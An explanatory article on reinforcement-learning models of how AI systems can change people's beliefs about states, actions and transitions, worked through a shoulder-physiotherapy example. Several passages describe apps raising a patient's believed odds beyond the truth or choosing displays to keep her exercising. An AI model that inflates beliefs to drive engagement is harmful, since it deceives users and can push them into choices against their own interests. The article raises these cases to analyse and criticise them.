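# AI interventions on how people perceive states, actions and transitions

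## How beliefs about a task shape what a person does

A perception-level intervention changes what a person does by changing what they believe about a task, without changing the task or its rewards. An app that plots a patient's shoulder mobility week by week can do this if the patient had underestimated how much the joint has improved. So can a map that shows a side street to a driver who thought there was only one way home, or a doctor who tells someone how often a treatment works. "Perception" here includes both what a person sees and feels and what they believe about things nobody can see, such as the chance that tomorrow's exercises will help.

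An AI system that chooses such interventions needs a model of how the person decides. A common model comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that deals with sequences of decisions whose rewards may come much later.

### The exercise programme as a Markov decision process

Take a patient recovering from a shoulder injury. Her physiotherapist has prescribed daily exercises. They hurt, and no single session makes a difference she can feel. A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes her task with five parts:

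- States are the situations she can be in at a given moment. Here they are the stages of the shoulder's recovery, plus a state for having given up the programme.
- Actions are the things she can do in a state: today's exercises, or skipping them.
- Transitions are the chances that an action in one state leads to another. A session might have a 0.5 chance of moving the shoulder one stage forward and a 0.5 chance of leaving it where it was.
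- Rewards measure how good or bad a state or action is for her. The effort and soreness of a session count as a small negative reward, a recovered shoulder as a large positive one.
- The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 for how much she values later rewards compared with immediate ones.

A small change in the discount factor, γ, can greatly change how much a person values a distant reward. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a reward of 1 that is fifteen steps away. It is worth 0.86 now if γ is 0.99, but only 0.21 if γ is 0.9. If γ is 0, the person cares only about the present step.

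"Markov" means that the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on what came before. If an old injury affects how the shoulder responds to exercise, the modeller has to include the injury in the state.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Its value is the total reward someone following it can expect, with each reward multiplied by γ for every step before it arrives. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest value.

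### The real task and the perceived model

The patient decides whether to exercise based on the transitions she believes in, but her shoulder heals according to the real ones. Her perceived model is her idea, accurate or not, of the state she is in, the actions open to her and what each action leads to. Someone who looks lazy or irrational to others may be choosing sensibly within a perceived model that is wrong.

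Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, built a method around the gap between how people think a task works and how it really works. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down between two flags. From the players' inputs, the researchers estimated what physics the players seemed to believe in, and this estimate explained the inputs better than the game's real physics did. Their software then inferred where a player expected an input to take the craft, and chose the action that would really take it there. This method changes the controls to fit the mistaken belief, which works for a simulated spacecraft but can't be done for a shoulder, where an intervention has to address the belief itself.

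This approach is based on the assumption that people plan well but have false beliefs. Real people also plan badly, and correcting their beliefs will not fix that.

### Behavior Model Reinforcement Learning

*Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to plan interventions on such a model. Frictionful tasks, like physiotherapy or an online course, need effort over a long period with little immediate gratification. The paper's framework, Behavior Model Reinforcement Learning (BMRL), has one MDP for the person and another for the AI system, whose actions are interventions that change a parameter in the person's MDP.

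At each step the system observes the person's state and last action, then does nothing, changes the person's reward or changes their discount factor. The person works out the best policy for the resulting MDP and acts on it, but the real transitions determine the next state. Any change to the reward or discount factor lasts only one step. The system gains reward when the person reaches the goal, and loses reward when the person drops out and each time it intervenes.

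The researchers model the person's MDP as a chainworld, a very small model whose states form a line from no progress to the goal, with a separate state for dropping out. Doing the exercises takes effort and has a fixed probability of moving the person one step toward the goal. Skipping them avoids the effort but risks slipping back a step or dropping out. The researchers keep the model small because an app may get only tens to hundreds of interactions with a user before it has to be good at helping them.

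Nofshin and colleagues proved that the best intervention plan for any chainworld person divides the line into three stretches, any of which may be empty. The system should intervene only in the middle stretch. Far from the goal, either no intervention would work or reaching the goal would take more interventions than it is worth. Close to the goal, the person will continue without help.

In simulations of 200 people over 15 episodes each, a system that planned with the chainworld reached the best possible performance sooner than the alternatives when the simulated people matched the chainworld exactly. It also beat every alternative in 9 of 12 tests where they differed slightly from it. These results exclude simulated people whom even a perfectly informed system could not have brought to the goal. The system has so far been tested only on simulated people, and the researchers write that psychologists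 have yet to verify the chainworld. Nofshin (2025), in *Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement Learning*, describes a study with language learners as still under way, and adds that different faults, such as short-sightedness and a low opinion of the goal, can produce the same behaviour.

A planner may do better with a slightly inaccurate model of how a person discounts the future. People's discounting is close to a hyperbola, steep at first and then flatter, whereas a constant γ implies the same proportion at every step. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) simulated people who discounted hyperbolically and let an AI system learn the task's transitions as it went along. The system did better with a well-chosen constant γ than with the hyperbolic model, which predicted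 the simulated people's valuations more accurately but caused the system to miss more interventions that they needed. These simulations did not test whether a slightly inaccurate model of a person's beliefs could also help.

BMRL as published in 2024 covers only two of the five parts. Nofshin and colleagues allowed the person's rewards and discount factor to be wrong, but assumed that the person perceived states, actions and transitions correctly. They left interventions on those three to future work. They intended the framework for people who already have a long-term goal, which the AI must not change.

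*Modeling Mobile Health Users as Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by much of the same group, narrows this gap a little because its model includes a mistaken belief about a transition. A user of a physiotherapy app might believe that exercise has a 0.1 chance of bringing progress when the true chance is 0.7. The user decides based only on the believed chance, which the app can raise, for example by showing graphs of progress so far.

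For simulated users who underestimated their chances, the app's best plan was to change the burden of exercising or the consequence of quitting while they were far from the goal, and to change their belief about their chances when they were nearer. Changing the belief may not be enough far from the goal because a probability cannot exceed 1, and even someone certain that every session helps may not find the exercises worthwhile. By contrast, the model does not limit how pleasant an app can make a session.

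In the same simulations, the app also raised the believed chance for far-sighted users, whose belief was already correct at 0.6. Shin and colleagues had rewarded the app for every session a user completed, whether the user's belief was accurate or inflated.

### One patient, two beliefs

The chainworld is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose the patient has three steps to go. Recovery is worth 10 to her, each session costs her 1 in effort, and her discount factor is 0.9. Nofshin and colleagues give the value of pursuing the goal as

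$$V = r_g\,q^{k} + r_b\,\frac{1-q^{k}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad q = \frac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

where $r_g$ is the goal reward (10), $r_b$ is the reward for one session (−1), $k$ is the number of steps to go (3) and $p$ is the chance that a session brings progress. The quantity $q$ is what one unit of reward, waiting one step further along, is worth today. It is below 1 because progress takes at least one session, and may take several.

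The formula comes from working backwards from the goal. One step away, a session gives the patient a reward of $-1$, and she then either reaches the goal or stays where she was. If $p$ is 0.5, the value of that position satisfies $V = -1 + 0.9\,(0.5 \times 10 + 0.5\,V)$, which gives 6.36. Two steps away, 6.36 replaces 10 in the equation, and the value is 3.39. Three steps away, it is 0.95.

That number has to be compared with the value of quitting, which the example sets to 0. This simplifies the paper's model, where the value of quitting has its own formula, made up of a positive reward for having left the programme, a penalty for lost progress and the chances of each. Shin and colleagues also used 0 as the default in their simulations, along with a goal reward of 10 and an effort cost of 1.

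If each session really has a 0.5 chance of bringing progress, the goal contributes 5.48 and the effort takes away 4.52. Continuing is therefore worth about +0.95, so the patient should carry on.

Now suppose she believes the chance is 0.3. She expects to wait longer for the goal, so it seems to contribute only 3.89, and she expects to need more sessions, so the effort seems to take away 6.11. Continuing seems worth about −2.23, so she quits. Her goal, her dislike of the exercises, her patience and her shoulder are the same in both cases.

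### A badge, a vivid future and accurate odds

An app could try to keep this patient going in three ways. It could add to the reward by offering a badge for each session. It could raise her discount factor, γ, by guiding her through episodic future thinking, in which a person imagines a future event as if it were happening now. Nofshin and colleagues give both of these as examples. The app could also change a transition in her perceived model by telling her the true odds. The formula gives the following values for a patient whose initial belief is 0.3. The sizes of the badge and of the change in γ are only illustrative.

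| Intervention | What changes | How continuing looks to her |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | −2.23 |
| Badge worth 0.5 per session | Net cost of a session falls from 1 to 0.5 | +0.83 |
| Imagining recovery | Discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.95 | −1.53 |
| Imagining recovery, with a very strong effect | Discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.99 | −0.40 |
| Accurate odds | Believed chance rises from 0.3 to 0.5 | +0.95 |

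Imagining the future never works for her, however vivid it is. She believes each session has a 0.3 chance of moving her forward one step, so she expects three steps to take ten sessions. The effort of ten sessions adds up to 10, which equals the value of the goal, so even a perfectly patient person with her beliefs would only break even. An app that mistook her for a short-sighted patient could keep asking her to imagine tennis and swimming until she deleted it.

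The badge gets her to exercise, but it doesn't correct her mistaken belief that the exercises do little. When the badges stop, she has no more reason to continue than she had before they started.

Both models assume that an intervention wears off by the next step, including the 2022 model's intervention on belief. This assumption is much less suitable for facts than for motivational messages, since a patient who learns the true odds on Monday will probably still know them on Tuesday. If corrected beliefs last, these models understate the value of correcting them.

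### How a belief about the state changes

The patient above knew how many steps she had left. Real patients have to infer it from observations, meaning whatever they see, hear or are told: an ache, a mirror, a physiotherapist's remark. The MDP then becomes a partially observable one, or POMDP, and in place of a known state the person has a belief, which assigns a probability to each state. *Reinforcement Learning* divides the updating of a belief into two moves, prediction and correction. The person first predicts where the last action has probably left things, using the transitions, and then shifts probability toward the states that make the new observation likely. In symbols,

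$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s')\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

where $b$ is the old belief, $b'$ the new one, $T$ the transition chances after action $a$, and $O$ the chance of observation $o$ in each state. Suppose the patient is sure she had three steps to go before today's session, and that a session has a 0.5 chance of bringing progress. Her prediction is an even split between three steps and two. Next morning the shoulder aches. If it aches on 80% of mornings without progress and on 40% of mornings after progress, the ache lowers her probability of having moved forward from 0.5 to 0.33.

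A patient who believes that sessions have only a 0.3 chance of success starts from a lower prediction, and the same ache lowers her estimate to 0.18. In this way, a mistake about transitions can also cause a mistake about states, so a patient who is too pessimistic about treatment may underrate the recovery she has already made.

Nobody does this calculation in their head, and *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes exact belief tracking as computationally intractable for any problem of reasonable size. The formula is still useful as a standard to measure people against. People can fall short of it by forgetting. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models people who update correctly and act optimally, but from a memory that decays. Its simulated walkers had to look at an object in one room of a maze, remember it, and later turn toward the matching object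 at a junction. At every step, each stored sighting of the object had a fixed chance of being lost. Walkers with perfect memory looked once and went straight to the right place. At a 40% chance of loss, they took extra looks before setting off, and at 70% they sometimes turned back to check again. Walkers that forgot immediately guessed without looking. The extra looks were the best response to an unreliable memory, though an observer who knew nothing about that memory might mistake them for indecision.

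Zhu and colleagues then added an AI assistant, which could do nothing, remind the walker of what it had seen, or suggest a direction. Reminders carried a small penalty and directions a larger one. The assistant could see the goal but had to infer the walker's memory from its movements. It learned to leave walkers with good memories mostly alone and to give forgetful ones more reminders and directions, usually just before the junction. For walkers who forgot almost immediately, it switched to directions, because they would forget a reminder before they could use it. Unlike a reminder, which corrects the walker's belief and lets the walker choose where to go, a direction gets the walker to the goal without correcting that belief.

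## Finding out which belief is wrong

An app can detect that a patient has given up her exercises, but not why. When the patient in the worked example knows the true odds, continuing is worth +0.95 to her, so she continues. Each patient below differs from her in one respect and quits.

| Patient | What differs | How continuing looks to her | What she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | Her discount factor is 0.8 instead of 0.9 | −0.56 | An earlier benefit, or help picturing recovery |
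| In more pain | A session costs her 1.5 instead of 1 | −1.31 | Easier exercises or pain relief |
| Doubtful | She believes a session has a 0.3 chance of bringing progress when the true chance is 0.5 | −2.23 | The true odds |
| Unaware of her progress | She believes five steps remain when three do | −2.67 | A measurement of her shoulder |
| Unaware of an option | She knows only of a long session costing 2, when one costing 1 works as well | −3.57 | To hear about the short session |

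The short-sighted patient and the patient in more pain perceive the task correctly. The doubtful patient is wrong about a transition, the patient unaware of her progress is wrong about the state, and the patient who knows only the long session is unaware of another available action.

Telling a patient a true fact doesn't help if she already believes it. The patient unaware of her progress already believes that half of all sessions work, so if the app tells her this, continuing still looks worth −2.67. Increasing motivation can also fail if a wrong belief is what stops the patient. Suppose that imagining recovery halves the gap between a patient's discount factor and 1. The short-sighted patient goes from 0.8 to 0.9 and starts exercising, but the patient who knows only the long session goes from 0.9 to 0.95, and continuing still looks worth −2.97.

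Misreading the patient in more pain harms her. Her beliefs are accurate, and unless someone makes the exercises easier, quitting is the better choice by her own standards. If an app mistook her for a doubter and kept raising the odds it quoted, she would exercise once it claimed a chance of 0.6. She would then endure sessions whose burden outweighs their benefit to her.

A badge worth 0.5 per session would get four of the five patients to exercise, all except the one who knows only the long session. The badge works for so many different reasons that a designer could learn almost nothing from its success about why a patient wasn't exercising.

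### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when several values of it fit the data equally well, so more of the same data will never show which one is right. The shoulder example has this problem. With three steps to go, a patient quits if her estimate of the chance is below a threshold that depends on her discount factor. The threshold is about 0.57 if the factor is 0.8, 0.43 if it is 0.9 and 0.36 if it is 0.95. Seeing her quit shows only that her estimate is below the threshold for her discount factor, and seeing her quit again next month shows the same thing.

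Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the rewards behind it, have studied the problem for decades. Economists have a parallel field, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count non-identifiability among the basic difficulties that both share. It remains even if the researcher knows the person's transitions and discount factor exactly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result: a person with rewards $r(s,a)$ behaves exactly like one with rewards

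$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$$

where $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. The person gets a bonus for being in a state and pays back the expected, discounted bonus of the next one. This raises the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best.

The wrong belief is harder to identify when the person may also be planning badly. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's rewards into behaviour, including any biases. They proved that for any behaviour and any rewards, some planner would turn those rewards into that behaviour. A patient who quits her exercises may want to recover but doubt that they work. Or she may want to stay injured and plan well, or want to recover but reliably choose the worst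 way to do it.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't reliably identify the right one. Reversing both the rewards and the planner adds very little to the description, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. Some absurd explanations are simpler than any sensible one, for instance that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Watching the person in more environments may not help either, because a planner that gets everything backwards can do so in all of them.

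An assumption about what the person wants or how she plans helps identify the false belief, but observation alone can't supply it. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and they point out that people must already share many such assumptions, because they often agree on who is being irrational. A physiotherapy app can assume that someone who signed up wants to regain the use of her shoulder. This is reasonable for most patients and makes it possible to look for a false belief. But an app that never revisits the assumption will treat a patient's change of mind as a mistake to correct.

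### A catalogue of biases

To look for a bias, a program needs a mathematical description of it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, start from the Bellman update, the step of working backwards from the goal that gave the patient's values earlier:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

A rational planner repeats this for every state until the values settle. Chan and colleagues produce each bias by altering one piece of it.

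| Piece of the update | Bias | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Noisy choice, or Boltzmann rationality | Usually picks better actions, sometimes worse ones |
| Transitions | Illusion of control | Overestimates how predictable outcomes are |
| Transitions | Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the chance of good or bad outcomes |
| Reward | Prospect bias | Weighs losses differently from gains |
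| Sum of present and future reward | Extremal bias | Judges an experience by its best moment |
| Discounting | Short-sightedness | Uses a low discount factor, plans only a few steps ahead or discounts hyperbolically |

The catalogue varies what a person expects an action to lead to, but it assumes that she knows which state she is in and what she can do. It therefore leaves out both the patient who is unaware of her progress and the patient who knows of only the long session. A diagnostic program built on it would have to misdiagnose both, for example as pessimists.

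For illusion of control, Chan and colleagues raise each transition chance to a power $n$ and rescale so that the chances add up to 1:

$$T_n(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{T(s' \mid s,a)^n}{\sum_{s''} T(s'' \mid s,a)^n}$$

If $n$ is 1, the person sees the true chances. As $n$ grows, the likeliest outcome comes to seem certain, and as $n$ approaches 0, all possible outcomes seem equally likely. Despite the name, this bias doesn't always encourage effort. If $n$ is 2, a patient whose sessions have a 0.7 chance of working believes the chance is 0.84, but a patient whose real chance is 0.3 believes it is 0.16. If the real chance is 0.5, the bias has no effect.

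For optimism, they tilt the chances toward outcomes the person would value:

$$T_\omega(s' \mid s,a) \propto T(s' \mid s,a)\; e^{\,\omega\,(r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s'))}$$

A person is optimistic if $\omega$ is positive and pessimistic if it is negative. If the patient with three steps to go has a true chance of 0.5 and an $\omega$ of −0.5, applying the formula once to her correct values gives a believed chance of about 0.25. One step from the goal, where success matters more, the same $\omega$ gives 0.16, so her pessimism deepens as she gets closer. Unlike the doubtful patient, who simply believes the wrong number, she starts from the true odds and distorts them every time, if the formula is taken literally. Telling her the true odds would therefore not correct her pessimism.

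Chan and colleagues simulated people with each bias, had a program infer their rewards from their behaviour, and checked its answers against the rewards they had built in. They used simulation because nobody knows a real person's true rewards well enough to check. The program did very badly when it assumed, as is usual, that people are rational apart from random noise. In some cases it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial guess. In one example, a person heads for a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a large one. The program infers that the large reward can't be worth much more to her. An app that made this mistake about a patient who doesn't look far ahead would infer that she doesn't much care about recovering.

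In many cases, the program did far better when it assumed the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength, than it did under the noisy-rational assumption. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another also did limited damage. For a designer, identifying the kind of fault a patient has is therefore more urgent than measuring its size.

A bias can even make a person's preferences easier to infer. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted, so their behavior revealed almost nothing about their preferences. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and their behavior revealed about half of the possible information about their preferences. The program could infer this only because its model of these drivers included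 their short planning horizon.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, worked out how much a wrong model of a person can distort the inferred rewards. In the worst case, a tiny error in the model leads to an enormous error in the rewards, but their proof has to place the person's quirks on exactly the actions in the data. They also proved that, if choice probabilities respond smoothly enough to rewards, the expected error in the rewards is at most proportional to the error in predicting behaviour. For a false belief about transitions, the error in predicting behaviour is itself at most

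$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_T$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward and $\Delta_T$ the largest gap between the believed and assumed transitions. The guarantee weakens quickly for patient people. Dividing by $(1-\gamma)^2$ multiplies the bound by 100 if γ is 0.9 and by 10,000 if it is 0.99.

Hong and colleagues also collected Lunar Lander games from 10 people. The error in the inferred rewards fell as they moved their assumed player from a near-perfect one toward a copy of the real players. This suggests that improving a model of human behaviour also improves the rewards inferred from it, though the proofs assume that only one set of rewards fits the data.

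### Inferring beliefs when the goal is known

If a researcher already knows what rewards someone is pursuing, only the person's beliefs are left to infer. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recommends collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards as a practical way around the impossibility results. Reddy and colleagues did this in the Lunar Lander study described earlier, where the goal was always to land between the flags.

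Their method starts with a guess at the player's beliefs about the physics. From these it computes $Q(s,a)$, the total reward the player would expect after each input, and assumes that the player chooses better-looking inputs more often:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

It then adjusts the guess to make the player's actual inputs as probable as possible. A single task is not enough, because if the flags never moved, the method could explain any input by supposing that the player expected it to lead straight to the flags. Reddy and colleagues therefore used nine landing sites and collected five games at each from every player. The belief that best explained the inputs was that the game ran more slowly, and with weaker forces, than it really did. The players seemed to underestimate gravity, and they often crashed.

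Besides good planning, the method assumes that a player's beliefs stay the same. This suits an experienced player better than a patient three weeks into treatment, whose beliefs may change with every session. A physiotherapy app would therefore also have to model how the patient learns. The beliefs also had to be simple, with at most seven adjustable numbers in the continuous tasks. The method depends heavily on knowing the goal. In a simulated grid world, a rival method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than this one.

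The study is also weaker evidence for individual diagnosis than it may seem, because the players shared the same mistake. Reddy and colleagues helped each new player using beliefs estimated from earlier players, then confirmed that the new player's own games led to the same estimate. An app for shoulder patients has to tell apart people whose mistakes differ. Reddy and colleagues cite earlier work by Anna Rafferty and others that comes closer to this. Their method infers a student's misconceptions from moves in an educational game and tailors hints to them, though it can only choose from misconceptions listed in advance.

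The other obstacle is a lack of data. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn route preferences. A health app has at most a few hundred interactions per patient, so it has to test a few candidate explanations instead of estimating a detailed model.

Zhu and colleagues limited the unknown to one number, the rate at which a simulated walker forgets what it has seen. Their program keeps many guesses at this rate. For each guess, it simulates several versions of what the walker might now remember, works out what a walker with those memories would do, and gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the actual move. The average error fell by 90% within 45 steps and by 95% within 78. Partway through one run, the program could not distinguish between forgetting rates of 0.4 and 0.6 until it had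 observed more steps, because both rates led to similar moves.

This is fast enough to be useful during a task, but the conditions favored the program. It had a map of the maze and a model of how the walker forgot, and the researchers had computed in advance how a walker with each of eleven forgetting rates would behave. Real patients forget in ways that no one has specified, and some who seem forgetful will be distracted or bored.

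### Changing the task to separate the causes

When two causes lead to the same behaviour in one task, a designer can look for another task in which they lead to different behaviour. For example, the designer could offer the shoulder patients a choice between 7 points now and 10 points in two steps, both guaranteed. The short-sighted patient, with a discount factor of 0.8, values the 10 points at 6.4 and takes the 7. The other four, with a discount factor of 0.9, value them at 8.1 and wait. The odds of recovery, the pain of a session and the number of steps left don't affect this choice, so it identifies the one patient whose problem is impatience. The test assumes that she discounts future points as she discounts her future health, which the designer would need to check.

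Ankile, Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering User Types*, offer a way to work out what can be learned about a user from her behaviour in a task before observing her. They model a user with two traits: short-sightedness (the discount factor) and confidence (the probability she assigns to an action achieving what she intends). They compute the best policy for every combination of the two and plot the combinations on a map, coloured by the resulting behaviour. An observer can learn about a trait only where the colour changes along that trait's axis, however long they watch.

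One of their maps covers a choice between a small reward close by and a large one far off, such as saving time by skipping exercises today or getting a fully working ankle. In their example, short-sighted users behave differently from far-sighted ones, but confident and doubtful users mostly behave alike. The map is different when a patient in the same treatment decides how hard to exercise. She must weigh a faster recovery against the risk of injuring herself again, and confidence changes how far-sighted users behave. An app may therefore learn more about a patient's confidence from how hard she chooses to exercise than from whether she turns up.

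A designer can also use the maps to choose what to try first on a new user, before the app knows anything about them. If behaviour varies mostly with the discount factor, intervening on it is more likely to work. Ankile and colleagues found that several standard reinforcement learning tasks share the same few map shapes, so a designer could work out a strategy on a small task and use it on a complicated one. The maps cover only the two traits, though, and were calculated without patient data, on the assumption that users perceive states, actions and rewards correctly.

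Other researchers have automated the choice of task. Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that even with many demonstrations in one environment, a program can learn rewards that fail after a minor change to it. Their algorithm searches for the environment where the remaining uncertainty about the rewards would harm performance most, and selects it for the next demonstration. Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues (2024), in *AMBER*, instead generate the environments expected to yield the most information. They report that their method finds informative environments efficiently and improves reward learning.

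Both algorithms learn rewards. To find a false belief with the same method, a designer would have to hold the rewards fixed and vary the task so that rival beliefs lead to different actions, as Reddy and colleagues did by hand when they moved the flags. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's warning about watching people in more environments, because varying the task can separate causes within a family of planners that the designer has already assumed, but can't show that the family is the right one. Varying the task is also easy in a game, but a physiotherapist can't prescribe a worse treatment to find out what a patient believes.

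### Asking people directly

Many false beliefs come out in conversation. A physiotherapist can ask a patient how far along she thinks she is, how many sessions in ten she expects to help, and which exercises she knows about. The doubtful patient answers three in ten. The patient unaware of her progress says she has five steps to go. The patient who knows only the long session doesn't mention the short one. The three questions tell these patients apart, which weeks of records might not do. The wording matters because asking a patient whether she has tried the short session tells her it exists, and then the physiotherapist can't learn whether she already knew.

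The method assumes that people can report their beliefs, but they often can't when the belief is part of a skill. In the Lunar Lander study, Reddy and colleagues asked players how far they agreed that they intuitively understood the game's physics. When they played unaided, the average rating was 4.58 out of 7, even though they played as if gravity were weaker than it was. The average rose to 6.00 when the software translated their inputs. The physics had not changed, but players felt they understood the game better because the software compensated for their mistake.

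People can also make a request without stating the belief behind it. *BASIS* (2026), a test of AI assistants, gives the example of a programmer who sees an error about a missing package and asks the assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment. If the assistant asks what the programmer wants, the programmer will repeat the request. The assistant has to work out which belief would lead to this request, then check on the computer whether that belief is true. The test's formal description gives more weight to a candidate belief if it explains the conversation well and if someone who saw that error could plausibly hold it.

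The app could weigh a patient's answers together with her behaviour in the same way. If she puts her chances at five in ten, knows how many steps remain and knows about the short session, but still quits, a false belief is an unlikely cause. The app should then check for pain or impatience before it tries to change her beliefs.

An assistant that finds a false belief must still decide whether the belief matters. The robot in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) compares where objects are with its estimate of where a person thinks they are. A language model then picks out the misplaced objects relevant to what the person is doing, and the robot mentions only those. *MindHelper* (2026) has a stricter rule, under which a robot stays silent about a false belief until it blocks the person's task. In its example, David is wrong about where an apple is, and the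 robot waits until he fails to find it, then fetches it from the refrigerator. By that rule, an app would not correct a patient who put her chance of progress at 0.45 instead of 0.5, since she still values continuing at +0.32 and does her exercises anyway.

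## Changing what a person takes the present situation to be

The simplest way to correct a belief about the state is to show the person a measurement. A patient who thinks she has five steps left may change her mind when she sees how much higher she can lift her arm than a month ago. But some mistakes persist even when the measurement is accurate, because the person misreads it the same way every time. Drivers tend to overestimate the distance to a car in a curved side mirror, which is why manufacturers engrave a warning on the glass.

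### Working backwards from the misreading

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, proposed altering the observation so that the person's usual misreading of it gives the right answer. They call the method assistive state estimation. Their 2018 study changed the controls of Lunar Lander to suit what players believed. The 2020 method leaves the controls alone and changes what players see. At each moment, the assistant does the following:

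1. It estimates the state from the true observations and the person's past actions.
2. For each observation it could show, it predicts what the person would then believe, using a model of how that person misreads things.
3. It shows the observation whose predicted belief is closest to its own.

In symbols, the assistant shows

$$\tilde o = \arg\min_{o}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(b \,\|\, \hat b_H^{\,o}\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(b \,\|\, \hat b_H^{\,o}\big)=\sum_{s} b(s)\,\log\frac{b(s)}{\hat b_H^{\,o}(s)}$$

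where $b$ is the assistant's belief and $\hat b_H^{\,o}$ is its prediction of the person's belief after seeing observation $o$. The quantity $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they match, and it becomes very large if the person all but rules out a state that the assistant considers likely.

In a hypothetical example, a physiotherapy app has measured a patient's shoulder and estimates a 90% chance that two steps remain and a 10% chance that three remain. It predicts how she would react to four displays.

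| What the app shows | Her predicted belief that two steps remain | Divergence from the app's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so she goes by this morning's ache | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| A chart of the past week | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| A chart since the injury | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| A message congratulating her on her progress | 0.99 | 0.14 |

The app shows the chart since the injury. If its objective were to keep her exercising, it would choose the congratulatory message, because the exercises seem more worthwhile to her the closer she thinks she is to recovery. The KL objective penalises that message for making her too sure.

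The assistant tries to give the person an accurate belief and leaves the decision to them, so it doesn't need to know what they are trying to do at that moment. In earlier work by Bühler and Weisswange, the system chose information that would lead people to the best action, so it had to know their rewards.

The assistant does need a model of the misreading. If nobody can supply one, it learns the model from the person's mistakes. After each attempt at a task, it asks what the person was trying to do and works out how someone who saw the state correctly would have acted. It then searches for the misreading that makes the person's real actions most probable, where the probability of an action is

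$$p(a;\theta)=\sum_{s}\pi(a\mid s)\;b_\theta(s)$$

Here $\theta$ describes the misreading, $b_\theta$ is what someone with that misreading would believe, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the chance that a competent person would choose action $a$ in state $s$. As in the 2018 study, the method attributes all errors to false beliefs rather than bad planning. It also assumes that people keep misreading the same way after the display changes. A player who notices that a gauge exaggerates might start to discount it, although Reddy and colleagues write that such adaptation tends to improve performance in practice.

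### Four tasks with twelve people

Twelve people tried the method on four tasks. For two of the tasks, the researchers told the assistant what the person's limitation was. In the first of these, participants had to recognise handwritten digits that appeared one row of pixels at a time. The assistant had access to the whole digit and tended to start with rows near the middle and rows with a lot of ink. Participants recognised digits much sooner this way than when the rows appeared from top to bottom. Average accuracy was only slightly higher than with a random order (74.2% against 71.7%).

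The second task was a driving game whose picture froze for a quarter of a second in every half second. People steered as if the frozen picture were current. The assistant predicted the car's current position and drew that instead. Participants scored substantially higher with the assistant's help, and their average agreement that they could keep the car on the road rose from 1.67 to 3.75 out of 7. An altered observation can replace the real one, as it did here, or overlay it through augmented reality.

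In the other two tasks, the assistant had to learn the misreading. Participants navigated a grid using messages that each named one object in front of them, but the map they had studied left out a third of the objects. The assistant inferred from their moves that messages about the missing objects were useless to them. It then mentioned only objects that were on the map and appeared in only one place, and participants reached their goals faster. It had to pool data from several participants to learn this, because any one participant's data was too noisy.

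The last task was a version of Lunar Lander in which players had to keep the craft level. The researchers made the craft hard to see against the background, so players relied on a separate line that showed its tilt. The assistant could only rotate this line. It learned that players acted as if the tilt were smaller than the line showed, so it exaggerated the tilt by a different amount for each player. For example, if someone reads a line at 10 degrees as 5 degrees, the assistant shows 10 degrees when the true tilt is 5. Players kept the craft more level with the exaggerated line than with the accurate one. They also reported that it was easier to tell when the craft was tilted, though not significantly easier to straighten it in time.

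The line gave a false reading, but it was a correcting intervention if it moved the player's belief closer to the truth. The experiment can't establish that it did, because the researchers had no way to measure what players believed. An exaggerated tilt might help just by making players react sooner, without giving them a better idea of the real angle.

Simulated users, whose beliefs can be inspected, provide some support for the intended explanation. One simulated user navigated a scanned house using the names of nearby objects. When the assistant chose which object to name, the probability the user typically assigned to its true position rose from about 0.18 to about 0.49, and the user reached its goal every time instead of 73% of the time.

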